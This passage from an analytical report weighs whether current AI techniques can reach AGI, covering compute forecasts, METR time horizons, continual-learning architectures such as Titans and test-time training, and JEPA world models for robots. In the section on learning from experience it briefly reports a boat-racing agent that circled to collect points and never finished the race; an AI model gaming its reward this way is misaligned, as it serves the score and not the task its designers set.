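In his other main estimate, Davidson guessed that AGI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as a system able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, though he found anything from ten times to a hundred million times plausible. With a range that wide, someone who sees AI do a fifth of office work can't tell whether AGI is one large training run away or many.

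### What the requirement does to the wait

A training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is roughly the largest with a published estimate. If AGI needs 10^30 FLOP with today's designs, developers must multiply that compute by 2,000. If compute grows fivefold a year, this takes ln 2,000 / ln 5 = 4.7 years. If better designs also triple what each FLOP achieves every year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year and the time falls to 2.8 years.

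The cost matters as much as the delay. Suppose the starting run cost $500 million and, as Cotra assumed, the price of computation halves every 2.5 years.

| Compute AGI needs with today's designs | Wait, compute growth alone | Cost of the final run | Wait, with better designs | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^30 FLOP | 4.7 years | $270 billion | 2.8 years | $21 billion |
| 10^35 FLOP | 11.9 years | $3,700 trillion | 7.1 years | $6 trillion |

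Compute can't grow fivefold a year for a decade, because by the tenth year a single run would cost about $300 trillion, more than twice the world's annual output. Cotra's ceiling of 1 percent of GDP is about $300 billion for the United States, so only the 10^30 row would be affordable. If spending leveled off at that ceiling while designs and chip prices kept improving, developers would reach the equivalent of 10^35 FLOP after a little over nine years. Even that estimate is optimistic, because designs may also improve more slowly once compute growth slows.

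If AGI would take 10^30 FLOP with current designs, a rich company could more or less get there by spending enough on compute, and architecture research would save it a couple of years and a great deal of money. If AGI would take 10^35 FLOP, no one could build it without large and continuing improvements in design.

### What has happened to the estimates

According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, Cotra and Davidson were close on how fast spending would grow and how fast chips would get cheaper, but they badly underestimated algorithmic progress. They expected efficiency to improve by about 30 percent a year, while Epoch AI's later figure was about 200 percent, a threefold gain. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months. She then assumed a slower rate because nobody had been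 able to practise on transformative AI itself. Matching an old program at an easy task turned out to be a poor guide to progress at the frontier. Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

In 2025 John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model, which moved its date for AGI from 2040 to about 2030. The retrospective credits faster growth in compute and algorithms, which alone moved the date only to late 2034. The rest of the change depends on Crox's guess, which he admits is hard to ground in evidence, that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks. From that he inferred that full automation would take about 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP, compared with about 10^36 in Davidson's central case.

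Other modellers still use Cotra's estimate of the compute required. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes its central value of 10^36.5 FLOP from her report and allows a range of 10^33 to 10^41. Even if effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, going from the bottom of that range to the top would take nearly seven years. Since 2020, forecasters have learned a lot about how fast developers are increasing effective compute, but much less about how much they will need.

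All these models also assume that the requirement is finite. Under that assumption, AGI arrives once effective compute has grown for long enough. The blogger nostalgebraist made a related complaint that Cotra's report was little more than an assumption that Moore's Law (the steady fall in the price of computing) would continue. But if a design lacks some necessary ability altogether, no amount of compute will supply it. For example, more chips won't enable a model with frozen weights to remember what happened last week. Davidson's model also leaves out data and training environments, which may run short long before compute does.

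The evolution anchor is the best reason to think that the compute requirement is finite, since a blind search on that scale did produce people. But 10^41 FLOP is 200 trillion times the largest published run, and it covers only the computation inside nervous systems, not the computation needed to simulate the animals' environment. Natural selection also differs from gradient descent. At most, the anchor supports the claim that current techniques would suffice with more compute than anyone could afford.

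### What the brain does and doesn't prove

Optimists point out that each human brain uses far less computation. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain does about as much computation as one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. Over 32 years that comes to 10^24 FLOP, and the largest published training run used about 500 times as much. If Carlsmith's estimates are roughly right, general intelligence is possible with an amount of computation that many companies can afford.

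But developers passed this mark years ago. Google's language model PaLM took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train in 2022, according to Epoch AI, and it was nowhere near AGI. Even at the top of Cotra's main range, 10^16 FLOP per second, the lifetime total is only 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the largest published run. So unless the brain does far more computation than that range allows, it must either learn much more efficiently than current models or start life with a great deal already in place. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor a weight of only 5 percent for a similar reason. Taken at face value, it implied that transformative AI should already have existed or been very close.

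Whatever people start life with has to fit into the genome, which holds about 750 million bytes. That is far too small to list the brain's connections one by one, so evolution must have supplied something closer to a compact recipe for a learner than a store of finished knowledge. This gives some reason to hope that the missing architecture is simple, but a simple architecture could still be hard to find.

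The brain is therefore evidence that an efficient algorithm exists, but not that it resembles the ones we use now. Sarma and colleagues make the same criticism of compute models in general, arguing that the people who build them assume, but have never demonstrated, that brain-equivalent compute leads to AGI.

### What networks can do in principle

Mathematicians have proved that neural networks can, in principle, compute almost anything. The universal approximation theorem shows that if a network has a single, wide enough layer of units between input and output, some setting of its weights will match any given continuous function, over a bounded range of inputs, as closely as desired. Other proofs show that transformers are Turing complete, which means that a transformer with unlimited steps and exact arithmetic could carry out any calculation a computer can. If thinking is a calculation,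 some transformer could do it.

These results are a good answer to the claim that a neural network could never represent human reasoning, but they are far too weak to show that current techniques suffice. Conway's Game of Life, in which squares on a grid turn on and off according to a few simple rules, is also Turing complete, but that doesn't make it a practical way to build AGI. "Wide enough" can also mean impractically wide. A hundred yes-or-no inputs have about 10^30 combinations, and if the correct outputs follow no pattern, the network may have to be almost as large as a list of every combination.

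Even if a network can represent a solution, training may not find it. Suppose a panel has 100 switches and a lamp that lights up when an odd number of switches in some secret group are on. A small network can represent this rule perfectly. But anyone who guesses the group and gets even one switch wrong will predict the lamp correctly exactly half the time. Since a nearly correct guess does no better than a completely wrong one, gradient descent has nothing to show it which way to adjust the weights. For current techniques to suffice, good weights must exist, as the proofs guarantee, and training must also be able to reach them at a cost somebody can afford.

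### The record so far

Most optimists are persuaded by the simpler argument that current techniques have improved for years and that people who predicted they would stop improving have usually been wrong.

The best-known measure is the "time horizon", which METR, an organization that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, run AI systems on the same tasks, and find the length of task at which a system succeeds half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, with signs of a faster pace more recently. By May 2026, METR's page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Seven doublings from 16 hours would bring the horizon to about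 2,000 hours, a full working year.

AGI might not need a horizon that long. The retrospective on Cotra's model suggests that people can split most projects into pieces that take less than a year, and that companies already manage with employees who leave within a year.

METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because its current set has too few tasks that long, so the trend has become hard to measure at the lengths that matter most. The tasks also mostly involve software, and succeeding half the time is a low standard for work that nobody checks. In a METR trial in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the trial is a warning that a system can do well on tests and still be little help on a real job.

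Epoch AI's Capabilities Index is broader because it puts many tests on one scale, using the method of Ho, Denain and colleagues. This helps with spotting a slowdown, but no point on the scale corresponds to AGI, and a rising average can hide an ability that isn't improving. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to address this in 2025 by scoring models on ten separate areas of human cognition. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, but that the profile remained very uneven, with long-term memory a critical weakness. If AGI requires every one of these areas, the weakest one matters more than the average.

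METR's rising trend line reflects research as well as scaling. The retrospective finds a bend in the trend around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Extending the line therefore assumes that developers will keep finding improvements of this kind. That assumption is reasonable, but it makes the trend weaker support for the claim that the techniques of any particular date were enough.

METR's results bear on Cotra's biggest unknown. The retrospective says that the shortest of her horizons is "ruled out", because models can already do tasks that take people seconds and they still aren't AGI. This confuses two kinds of horizon. METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is how long a learner waits for useful feedback. Models get most of their knowledge from predicting the next token, with feedback at every token, yet some can now finish jobs that take a person a day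 or more. Reinforcement learning on longer tasks accounts for part of this ability, but it still looks like evidence that training with short horizons can produce long-horizon skills, which would favour a requirement nearer 10^32 than 10^37.

### Where informed people stand

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is the most prominent believer in continuation. *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes him as saying that if you "eyeball the rate at which these capabilities are increasing", you would expect to get there by 2026 or 2027. In January 2026 he predicted models at the level of Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Sarma and colleagues describe the mechanism he has in mind as a loop in which models that are good at coding and research help produce the next generation. His case therefore doesn't depend on today's designs being enough, because models could also help find a new architecture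 if one were needed.

A survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published in March 2025 challenges the optimists' view. Of its 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. But the question was about scaling, so Yann LeCun could have answered "very unlikely" and still believed that a different neural network, such as his JEPA, would work.

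Reports of the survey tend to omit this distinction. In *Beyond big models*, an article for IBM, Brodsky writes that most of the researchers think deep learning alone isn't enough, which is a much stronger claim. Francesca Rossi, a past president of the association, holds something like that view and wants to combine neural networks with explicit rules. She told Brodsky that models could solve olympiad problems at gold-medal level and still fail at simple arithmetic.

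The survey is also getting old. When it appeared, reasoning models had been available for about six months, and researchers in this field change their minds quickly. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier. The mathematical results of 2026 would probably shift some answers, but they don't fully meet Rossi's objection about inconsistency, because a system can produce brilliant results and still be unreliable.

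Demis Hassabis is between these camps. Besides giving roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are missing, he has described Google DeepMind's effort as half scaling and half innovation, and said he expects AGI to need both. On the definition that leaves architecture open, his view implies a somewhat better than even chance that current techniques suffice. This is because a missing idea could be a new kind of memory or a new training objective for a neural network, and either would still be an arrangement of current techniques. Much of that chance depends on designs that nobody has built yet.

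## Learning after training and from few examples

People who think current models lack something essential most often point to continual learning and sample efficiency. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after training, without losing earlier skills. Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. A new employee has both abilities, since she learns the firm's habits within weeks, often after hearing something once, and keeps the skills she already had. Jerry Tworek, a former senior researcher at OpenAI, considers continual learning essential for AGI, according to The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns*. He founded Core Automation to work on both abilities.

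### Why a model forgets

Because a released model's weights stay fixed, a user's correction lasts only as long as the context, which is the text the model is currently working on. In the next conversation, the model makes the same mistake. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

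The obvious remedy is to keep training the model on its own conversations, but training on new material tends to damage old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. It can happen even in a model with only two weights, which multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Suppose both weights are 1, so the inputs (1, 1) correctly give 2. The model is then trained to give 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its input, so it raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1. The model now gets the new case right, but the inputs (1, 1) give 4 instead of 2.

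Weights of 3 and −1 would have fit both lessons, so the model had enough capacity to learn them. Training missed this solution because the loss was computed only on the new example.

Developers can avoid this by mixing old examples with the new ones, but then they have to keep the old data and pay to process it again. Another method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for changing the weights that mattered most to earlier tasks. The penalty protects old skills but also makes it harder for the network to learn new ones.

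Learning within the context avoids overwriting because it doesn't change the weights. It works surprisingly well: a model can pick up a company's terminology from a few examples, or start translating an unfamiliar language from a grammar book. But with ordinary attention, each new token takes more compute as the context grows, and lessons can still interfere with each other. Behrouz and his co-authors gave models material on two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, and asked for translations into English. When the models were given both languages in sequence, ordinary in-context learning did much worse than when they were given only one, and performance fell almost to what the models could do from pretraining alone.

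The context also doesn't change how a model interprets what it reads. The layers that turn each token into something attention can use don't change after pretraining. Notes can give a model new facts and procedures, but it has to interpret them again every time, with no more skill than the first time, whereas a person who has practised for a year no longer needs the notes.

### How much less data people need

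A child hears roughly 100 million words while growing up, and developers train large models on more than 10 trillion tokens, about 100,000 times as many. The Decoder reports that Flapping Airplanes, another company looking for more efficient learning methods, estimates that people are 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more data-efficient than current models. The word count comparison supports only the lower end of that range.

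Driving gives a similar figure. Florida requires learners to log 50 supervised hours, which at 30 miles an hour is 1,500 miles. Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on real roads, according to Transformer, or about 130,000 times as many. The ratio overstates the difference, because Waymo's total includes miles driven long after the system had learned to drive, and because a teenage learner has already spent 16 years learning how objects and people move.

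Evolution gives children a head start as well. Newborns minutes old prefer patterns that resemble faces. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told the publication Transformer that people may not be better at learning in general, only at learning what matters in the human world. But the genome is too small to hold much ready-made knowledge, so the head start must consist mostly of a good way of learning and a tendency to notice the right things. A better architecture could in principle supply both.

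Children also learn by seeing and acting, which a word count leaves out. If the eyes send the brain a million bytes a second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has taken in about 58 trillion bytes, compared with about 40 trillion in 10 trillion tokens of text. Most of this visual data is repetitive, though, and children born blind still learn to speak and reason well, so sight can explain only part of the gap. Action may explain more. A child can drop a cup to find out whether it will break, but a model in pretraining can learn this only from the text it is given.

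Core Automation is aiming for a model that needs 100 times less data, which would close two of the five orders of magnitude in the gap. The scaling law gives an idea of how hard that is. With the constants for C4, reaching the same loss with 1 percent of the tokens means cutting the data constant B to about a fifth of its value, and closing the whole gap of 100,000 means cutting it to less than a fiftieth.

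Flapping Airplanes expects to need foundational changes, including new loss functions and possibly a replacement for gradient descent. Networks that learn without gradient descent fall outside this report's definition of current techniques, so if the company built AGI with one, that would be evidence against the premise that current techniques suffice.

The ratio of 100,000 may also be the wrong measure. It compares a child with a network that starts from random weights, but a developer pays for that initial training once and can then copy the result any number of times. An employer cares more about how many examples the trained model needs to learn a new skill. If the skill resembles something in its training, a few examples in the context may be enough. Unfamiliar, poorly documented skills are harder to learn because there is little material to train on or write in the notes.

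### Memory layers that change during use

Several proposed designs give the network a memory that it updates as it reads. The simplest version is a grid of numbers. For each token, the layer produces a key, which works like a label, and a value, the content to store under that label. Basic linear attention adds each new pair to the grid, and multiplying the grid by a key retrieves what is stored under that key. Linear attention never removes old entries, so if a meeting moves from 5 o'clock to 7 and the layer stores both times under the same key, it later retrieves their sum, 12.

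The delta rule corrects the old entry. The layer first looks up what M holds for the key, compares that with the new value, and writes only the difference:

M_new = M_old + β(v − M_old k)kᵀ

β sets how much of the error to correct. If β is 1 and k has length 1, a correction of 2 changes a stored 5 to 7. This correction is one step of gradient descent on the squared error, so the layer does a small amount of training at every token. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) explains that in Moonshot AI's version, Kimi Delta Attention, different parts of the memory also fade at different rates.

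Developers already use the delta rule in very large models. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has three delta-rule layers for each layer of full attention, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and a context of a million tokens, and SemiAnalysis lists Kimi Delta Attention among its main components. So models that update a memory during use can be trained at the largest scale. But each new conversation starts with a fresh grid, so Kimi K3, like other models, doesn't keep what it learned in earlier conversations.

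Google researchers took the idea further with Titans. Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni (2025), in *Titans*, replaced the grid with a small neural network whose weights change as it reads, while ordinary attention handles the recent text. Two equations control the changes:

S_new = ηS_old − θ∇ℓ

M_new = (1 − α)M_old + S_new

M now stands for the small network's weights, and ∇ℓ is the gradient of its error in retrieving the value for the current key. When the memory predicts a value badly, the gradient is large and the memory changes more. The researchers call this gradient "surprise". The term ηS_old carries some of that surprise forward, so the memory also stores what comes just after an unexpected event. The forgetting rate α controls how much old content is erased to make room for new content. The model sets η, θ and α separately for each token.

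The largest Titans model in the paper had 760 million parameters and was trained on 30 billion tokens. The two best versions averaged 52.5 percent on eight language and common-sense tests, against 48.6 percent for a modern transformer of the same size. The strongest existing hybrid, a delta-rule model with some attention, scored 51.4 percent, about one point below Titans. *Titans Revisited* (2025), an attempt to rebuild the system, found the results difficult to reproduce because the original paper included no code and left several design choices unclear.

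*Nested Learning*, from an overlapping team, starts from the observation that a transformer has only two speeds. Attention responds to every token, while the feed-forward layers, which hold much of the model's knowledge, never change after training. The team's design, Hope, adds speeds in between by putting several feed-forward blocks in a row and updating some every few hundred tokens and others only after thousands. The fast blocks adapt quickly but soon lose what they learned, which the model can partly recover from the slow blocks. These blocks follow a version of Titans that also adjusts how it learns.

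The most relevant experiments converted Llama 3 models, with about 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, by making their feed-forward blocks adjustable and training them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then sorted texts into categories that were introduced in stages, such as 77 kinds of customer question at a bank. Hope was more accurate than elastic weight consolidation, a system with a separate external learner, and in-context learning in Llama models with the same extra training. In the test with Manchu and Kalamang, a version with three extra levels of memory learned both languages in sequence and nearly matched the results of in-context learning on one language at a time. This is direct evidence that a different memory reduces forgetting, although sorting short texts is much simpler than learning a profession.

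The team also trained smaller models from scratch. The first two rows below give average scores on general language tests, and the others measure exact recall from a text.

| Test | Transformer | Titans | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
| General tests, 760 million parameters, 30 billion tokens | 50.1 | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| General tests, 1.3 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.0 |
| Recall of facts from web pages (SWDE) | 71.4 | 60.8 | 65.9 |
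| Recall of facts from documents (FDA) | 67.3 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

Hope's lead over the transformer grew from 2.2 points to 4.7 at the larger size, which is encouraging, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. The comparison also depends on training details. At 760 million parameters, the version of Titans without attention led the transformer by 2.9 points in the first paper but by only 1.6 in the second, which used a different mix of training text. The transformer still does clearly better on tasks that require exact details, because it keeps every token while the other two compress their input.

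### Training on the text while reading it

Test-time training applies the same idea to the language model's ordinary weights. The method that Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, tested works as follows:

1. The model reads about 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it, as in pretraining.
2. It computes the loss on those predictions and takes one gradient step.
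3. The step changes only certain feed-forward layers in the last quarter of the network. Each of these has an unchanging partner layer, which protects knowledge from pretraining.
4. The model reads the next 1,000 tokens with the new weights. Attention covers only the latest 8,000 tokens, so anything older has to survive in the weights.

In a small demonstration, a conventionally trained network gained little from these update steps during use. Researchers have to train the starting weights for the method, so a company can't simply switch it on in a model it already has. In this training, researchers run the updates on each training text and then adjust the starting weights to lower the loss after those updates.

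The largest model had 3 billion parameters and trained on 164 billion tokens. At every context length up to 128,000 tokens, it predicted text slightly better than a transformer with full attention, and at the longest length it processed text 2.7 times as fast. Two other designs with compressed memories, Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, fell behind full attention as the context grew.

The model was very poor at exact recall. When Tandon and colleagues hid a passkey in 128,000 tokens of other text, the model found it 6 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for full attention. They also tested a memory they describe as similar to the one in Titans. It found the passkey 43 percent of the time in 16,000 tokens, whereas the best version of Titans scored 98.4 percent on the same kind of test in its own paper. The models differed in size and training, so the results don't strictly contradict each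 other, but the difference is large enough to justify waiting for more independent tests.

The limited scale of the evidence is a stronger objection to test-time training than poor recall, because people forget exact details too, and an assistant can keep passkeys in a file. The method's largest run took about 3 × 10^21 FLOP by the 6ND rule, and the largest training run with a published estimate used about 170,000 times as much. In the smaller models, the method's advantage shrank as compute increased, then leveled off at around 760 million parameters. The researchers expect the advantage to hold in large commercial runs, but that extrapolates far beyond the scale they tested.

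The learning is just as limited in duration. The model starts each new text from the same initial weights, so it loses what it learned from the previous one. After special training for the task, Hope handled texts of up to 10 million tokens, but the test involved finding and combining facts within one long document. None of these experiments had a model accumulate skills over months of varied work, which is what people usually mean by the continual learning AGI needs.

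The test-time training result suggests that a "new architecture" for learning might be mostly a new training method. With the updates turned off, the slightly modified network had a loss of 2.825, against 2.827 for the ordinary transformer, so almost all the improvement came from the training method. If continual learning needs a breakthrough of this sort, that breakthrough would still be an arrangement of current techniques.

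### Learning mainly from experience

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student David Silver favor a larger change. They think intelligence comes mainly from acting and learning from the consequences. Transformer reports that Silver wants reinforcement learning to produce the intelligence itself, without imitating human data, rather than just improve a pretrained model. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, is pursuing this but has no product yet.

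The basic method is temporal difference learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto described in the 1980s. A system estimates how well things will go from its current position, acts, and makes a new estimate. If a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 60 percent and then, one move later, at 40 percent, the first estimate was probably too high. With a learning rate of 0.1, the program lowers it to 58 percent without waiting for the end of the game. Like the delta rule, this method corrects a prediction by a fraction of its error, but it learns from the results of the system's own actions. The system can keep learning for as long as it acts, in principle with no separate training stage.

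The best evidence for learning from experience is AlphaZero, which Silver's team at DeepMind introduced in 2017. Given only the rules of chess, it learned by playing against itself and beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. This showed that a network can surpass human experts without human examples. But AlphaZero needed millions of games, far more than any grandmaster plays. Learning from experience can supply unlimited new data where a simulator is exact and takes little compute, as in chess, but it doesn't make the learner sample-efficient. That matters for tasks such as running a company or a clinical trial, which nobody can repeat a million times to see what works.

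Games also provide an unambiguous reward, unlike most work. In an early OpenAI experiment with a boat-racing game, the system received points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled endlessly to collect them and never finished the race. People manage when it is unclear which action deserves credit, but Transformer notes that current models still struggle. Silver's program clearly uses current techniques in the sense the sufficiency premise requires, because it trains neural networks by reinforcement learning, but its results so far come from much narrower settings than AGI would have to handle.

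### Whether workarounds would be enough

A model with fixed weights might be able to do most economically valuable work without any of these designs, by combining longer contexts, written notes that it can reread, and frequent retraining. If a job involves reading and writing 20,000 tokens a day, a context of a million tokens holds 50 working days, and notes can preserve the important points from before that. Every month or two, the developer can train a new version on what the deployed copies have learned, mixing in older data to prevent forgetting. Each lesson then reaches every copy at once, whereas an employer has to train each human worker separately.

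The record so far partly supports this reply. By METR's measure, models with fixed weights went from completing tasks that take people minutes to completing tasks that take people 16 hours or more, without any continual learning in the strict sense. Many jobs also change slowly enough that a month's delay does little harm.

But retraining depends on sample efficiency. A problem that comes up three times in one office leaves three examples, and ordinary training may need thousands. The office may also refuse to send its records to the developer. Notes work well for lessons that somebody can put into words, such as which supervisor has to approve an invoice, but less well for skills like judging whether a client is about to leave, which people acquire by handling many cases and often can't explain. It is uncertain how much of the economy depends on such skills, and whether a model that has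 read about thousands of similar clients already has most of these skills. The workarounds look much more promising for meeting the RAND definition of AGI than the stricter TED-AI definition.

A long trial in an unfamiliar job could distinguish between the two views. Researchers would choose work that didn't exist when the model was trained, such as supporting a new and complicated software product. They would give it to a leading model and to skilled people who were also new to it. The model would have a long context, notes and monthly retraining, and the researchers would measure the quality of its work after every hundred cases for a year. They would also run a version with the same budget that updates its weights as it works, and retest its old skills during the trial.

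If the fixed model stopped improving while the people and the updating version kept improving, Tworek would have strong evidence that AGI needs continual learning. If the fixed model improved as quickly as both, continual learning would be a way to make AGI cheaper, but firms could build AGI without it.

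## World models, planning and new concepts

A model that kept learning on the job could still perform poorly if it couldn't predict the results of its actions. Yann LeCun, who chairs the startup AMI Labs, thinks language models have this defect. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him as saying in 2025 that scaling them up will never produce human-level AI. He wants systems built around a world model, an internal model that predicts how a situation changes, including in response to actions.

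His argument has three premises:

1. A network that learns by predicting the next token doesn't learn how the world responds to actions.
2. Reliable action requires planning, which means predicting what each possible action would do and choosing the best.
3. More scale won't supply those predictions, because next-token training is the wrong way to learn them.

In an April 2026 lecture at Brown University, LeCun said that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcome of their actions. He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that he doesn't understand how anyone can think of building agents without that ability.

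LeCun doubts that scaling is enough because he thinks text is unusually easy to predict. A network can assign a probability to each of, say, 100,000 possible next tokens. But a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades, has about 10^24,082 possible versions, too many for any network to list. According to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), he calls LLMs "completely useless, essentially" for video and industrial sensors, and thinks this is why nobody has a domestic robot.

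The planning premise is weaker than LeCun makes it sound. A coding agent can run a program, see it fail and undo the change, so it needs little foresight. Foresight matters much more in surgery or a chemical plant, where a mistake may be permanent. LLMs can also predict many consequences in words, since their training text includes many accounts of what people did and what happened next. Whether those predictions are accurate enough to act on probably varies a lot with the kind of work.

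### Predicting encodings instead of pixels

LeCun's alternative is JEPA, the design that predicts an abstract summary of its input. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, trained a version on more than a million hours of internet video, in these steps:

1. Software cuts a clip into small blocks and hides some of them.
2. An encoder network turns the visible part, x, into lists of numbers, called its encoding.
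3. A second encoder, a slowly changing copy of the first, encodes the complete clip, y.
4. A predictor network takes the encoding of x and the positions of the hidden blocks, Δ, and predicts the encodings of those blocks.
5. Gradient descent adjusts the first encoder and the predictor to reduce the error.

The error for the hidden blocks is

|P(Δ, E(x)) − E′(y)|

where E is the first encoder, E′ is the slow copy and P is the predictor. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted numbers and the actual ones.

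Training that compared pixels would penalize the network for each blade of grass it misplaced in a field, although nobody could predict where every blade would be. An encoding can leave out the grass and keep the path of a ball rolling across the field.

An encoding can also leave out everything. If the encoder produced the same numbers for every clip, the predictor would always be right, but the encoding would be useless. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026), which applies the design to driving, calls this representation collapse.

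V-JEPA 2 relies on the slow copy to prevent the encoder from giving every clip the same encoding. The copy's weights are a running average of the first encoder's weights, and gradient descent never changes them directly, so training can't reduce the error just by moving the target towards the prediction. A constant encoding would still have zero error, so this practical safeguard doesn't guarantee that training will avoid one. Other versions of JEPA add a term to the loss that favors encodings that carry information, for example by penalizing any number in the encoding that hardly varies from clip to clip.

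### What the robots could do

Video shows what happens in the world but not what a robot's own movements will do. Assran and colleagues therefore froze the encoder and trained a new 300-million-parameter predictor on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. The predictor uses the current frame, the arm's position and a proposed movement to estimate the encoding of the next frame.

To plan, the system encodes a picture of the desired result. It tries 800 random movements in the predictor, keeps the ones whose predicted encodings come closest to the goal, and samples again around those. After ten rounds the arm makes one real movement, and the search starts over. Each movement takes 16 seconds of computation.

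The researchers tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. They made ten attempts at each task in each laboratory, so a single attempt changes the averages below by five percentage points. Octo, the comparison system, chooses movements from images without predicting what the movements will do.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
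| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

In one of the laboratories, the team also tried planning with Cosmos, a video-generating model. It needed four minutes per movement and never completed a pick-and-place task, which supports LeCun's preference for encodings. Other generators also have trouble with physics. Transformer reports that agents can act in scenes from Google's Genie 3 for only a few minutes and can do little beyond walking and jumping.

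For pick-and-place, though, the researchers gave V-JEPA 2 two intermediate pictures, one with the object in the gripper and one with it near its destination. The system switched from one picture to the next on a fixed schedule. By dividing the job into stages, the researchers had already done a large part of the planning. They had also tried camera positions by hand until one worked.

Planning further ahead is difficult because prediction errors build up and the number of possible sequences multiplies. With ten options per movement, there are 10^18 possible sequences of 18 movements. V-JEPA 2's planner has one level of abstraction. In a 2022 position paper, LeCun proposed predicting and planning at several levels (abstract reposted by Benzon in *Yann LeCun A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*).

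Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, dropped the intermediate pictures and gave the system only the final one. They trained predictors with up to 8 billion parameters on 15,000 hours of video from 12 kinds of robot. On a real arm, the largest predictor succeeded in 67 percent of attempts at grasping, 50 percent at lifting and 27 percent at pick-and-place. On the same three tasks, π0.5, which turns images and a written instruction into movements, succeeded in 5, 0 and 53 percent of attempts.

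The comparison wasn't fair, because the two systems had different training and different kinds of goal. Zholus and colleagues suspect that π0.5 failed at lifting because verbs like "lift" are rare in the robot data. Still, π0.5 didn't search through predicted outcomes, and it did about twice as well as the other system on the task with the most stages. This counts somewhat against the claim that planning needs a world model.

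### Scaling a world model

RoboJEPA also gives the best evidence so far on whether this kind of model improves with scale. Zholus and colleagues fitted prediction error to training compute, C, with the formula

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

Here E again means the error floor, not an encoder, and A, α and γ are fitted constants. The exponent changes with compute, unlike in an ordinary power law. On the real-robot data, doubling the compute removes about 15 percent of the error above the floor at 10^20 FLOP and about a quarter of it at 10^22. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters closely predicted the errors of the 4-billion and 8-billion models.

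In simulation, the ability to move the gripper to a chosen position appeared at about 10^20 FLOP, getting around an obstacle at between 10^21 and 10^22, and pushing an object towards a target at about 10^22.

But compute helped reliably with obstacles only after the researchers changed the last phase of training to predict ten steps ahead and added sharper images. Before that, the predictors had trained by looking two steps ahead, and size made so little difference that one with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. This supports LeCun's view that scale can't make up for unsuitable training, although the model in this case was a JEPA, the kind he advocates.

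The change also lowered the fitted floor, so some of the error that had looked unavoidable came from the training recipe. Even so, by 10^22 FLOP the floor accounts for more than nine tenths of the remaining error on the real-robot data. Zholus and colleagues expect further progress to depend on more varied data rather than on more parameters alone.

Their largest run used only about a five-thousandth of the compute of the largest published run, so the data ran short very early. Developers found trillions of words on the internet, but somebody has to record robots or people doing chores. Transformer reports that startups now pay people to cook and do laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads. The head of Odyssey, a world-model company, told Transformer that today's general-purpose world models are "sort of GPT-2 equivalents".

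Better designs may get more out of existing data. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organizes its predictions around objects, whereas V-JEPA divides the picture into a grid of patches. In planning tests with a robot arm, the object-based model succeeded 86.1 percent of the time, compared with 35.2 percent for V-JEPA 2.1. Changing the predictor but keeping the patches raised success to 58.3 percent. Half of the redesign was therefore a clear improvement by itself, and good designs are much easier to find when partial changes help. However, the tests involved tasks like rotating and placing objects, and nobody knows whether the same changes would help a system plan a product launch.

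### Whether next-token predictors model the world

LeCun's first premise is an empirical claim, and Transformer describes two experiments that bear on it. They look contradictory at first.

In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT-style transformer on lists of moves from Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares and flip each other's discs. The network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity to predict what was on each square, and the probes were usually right.

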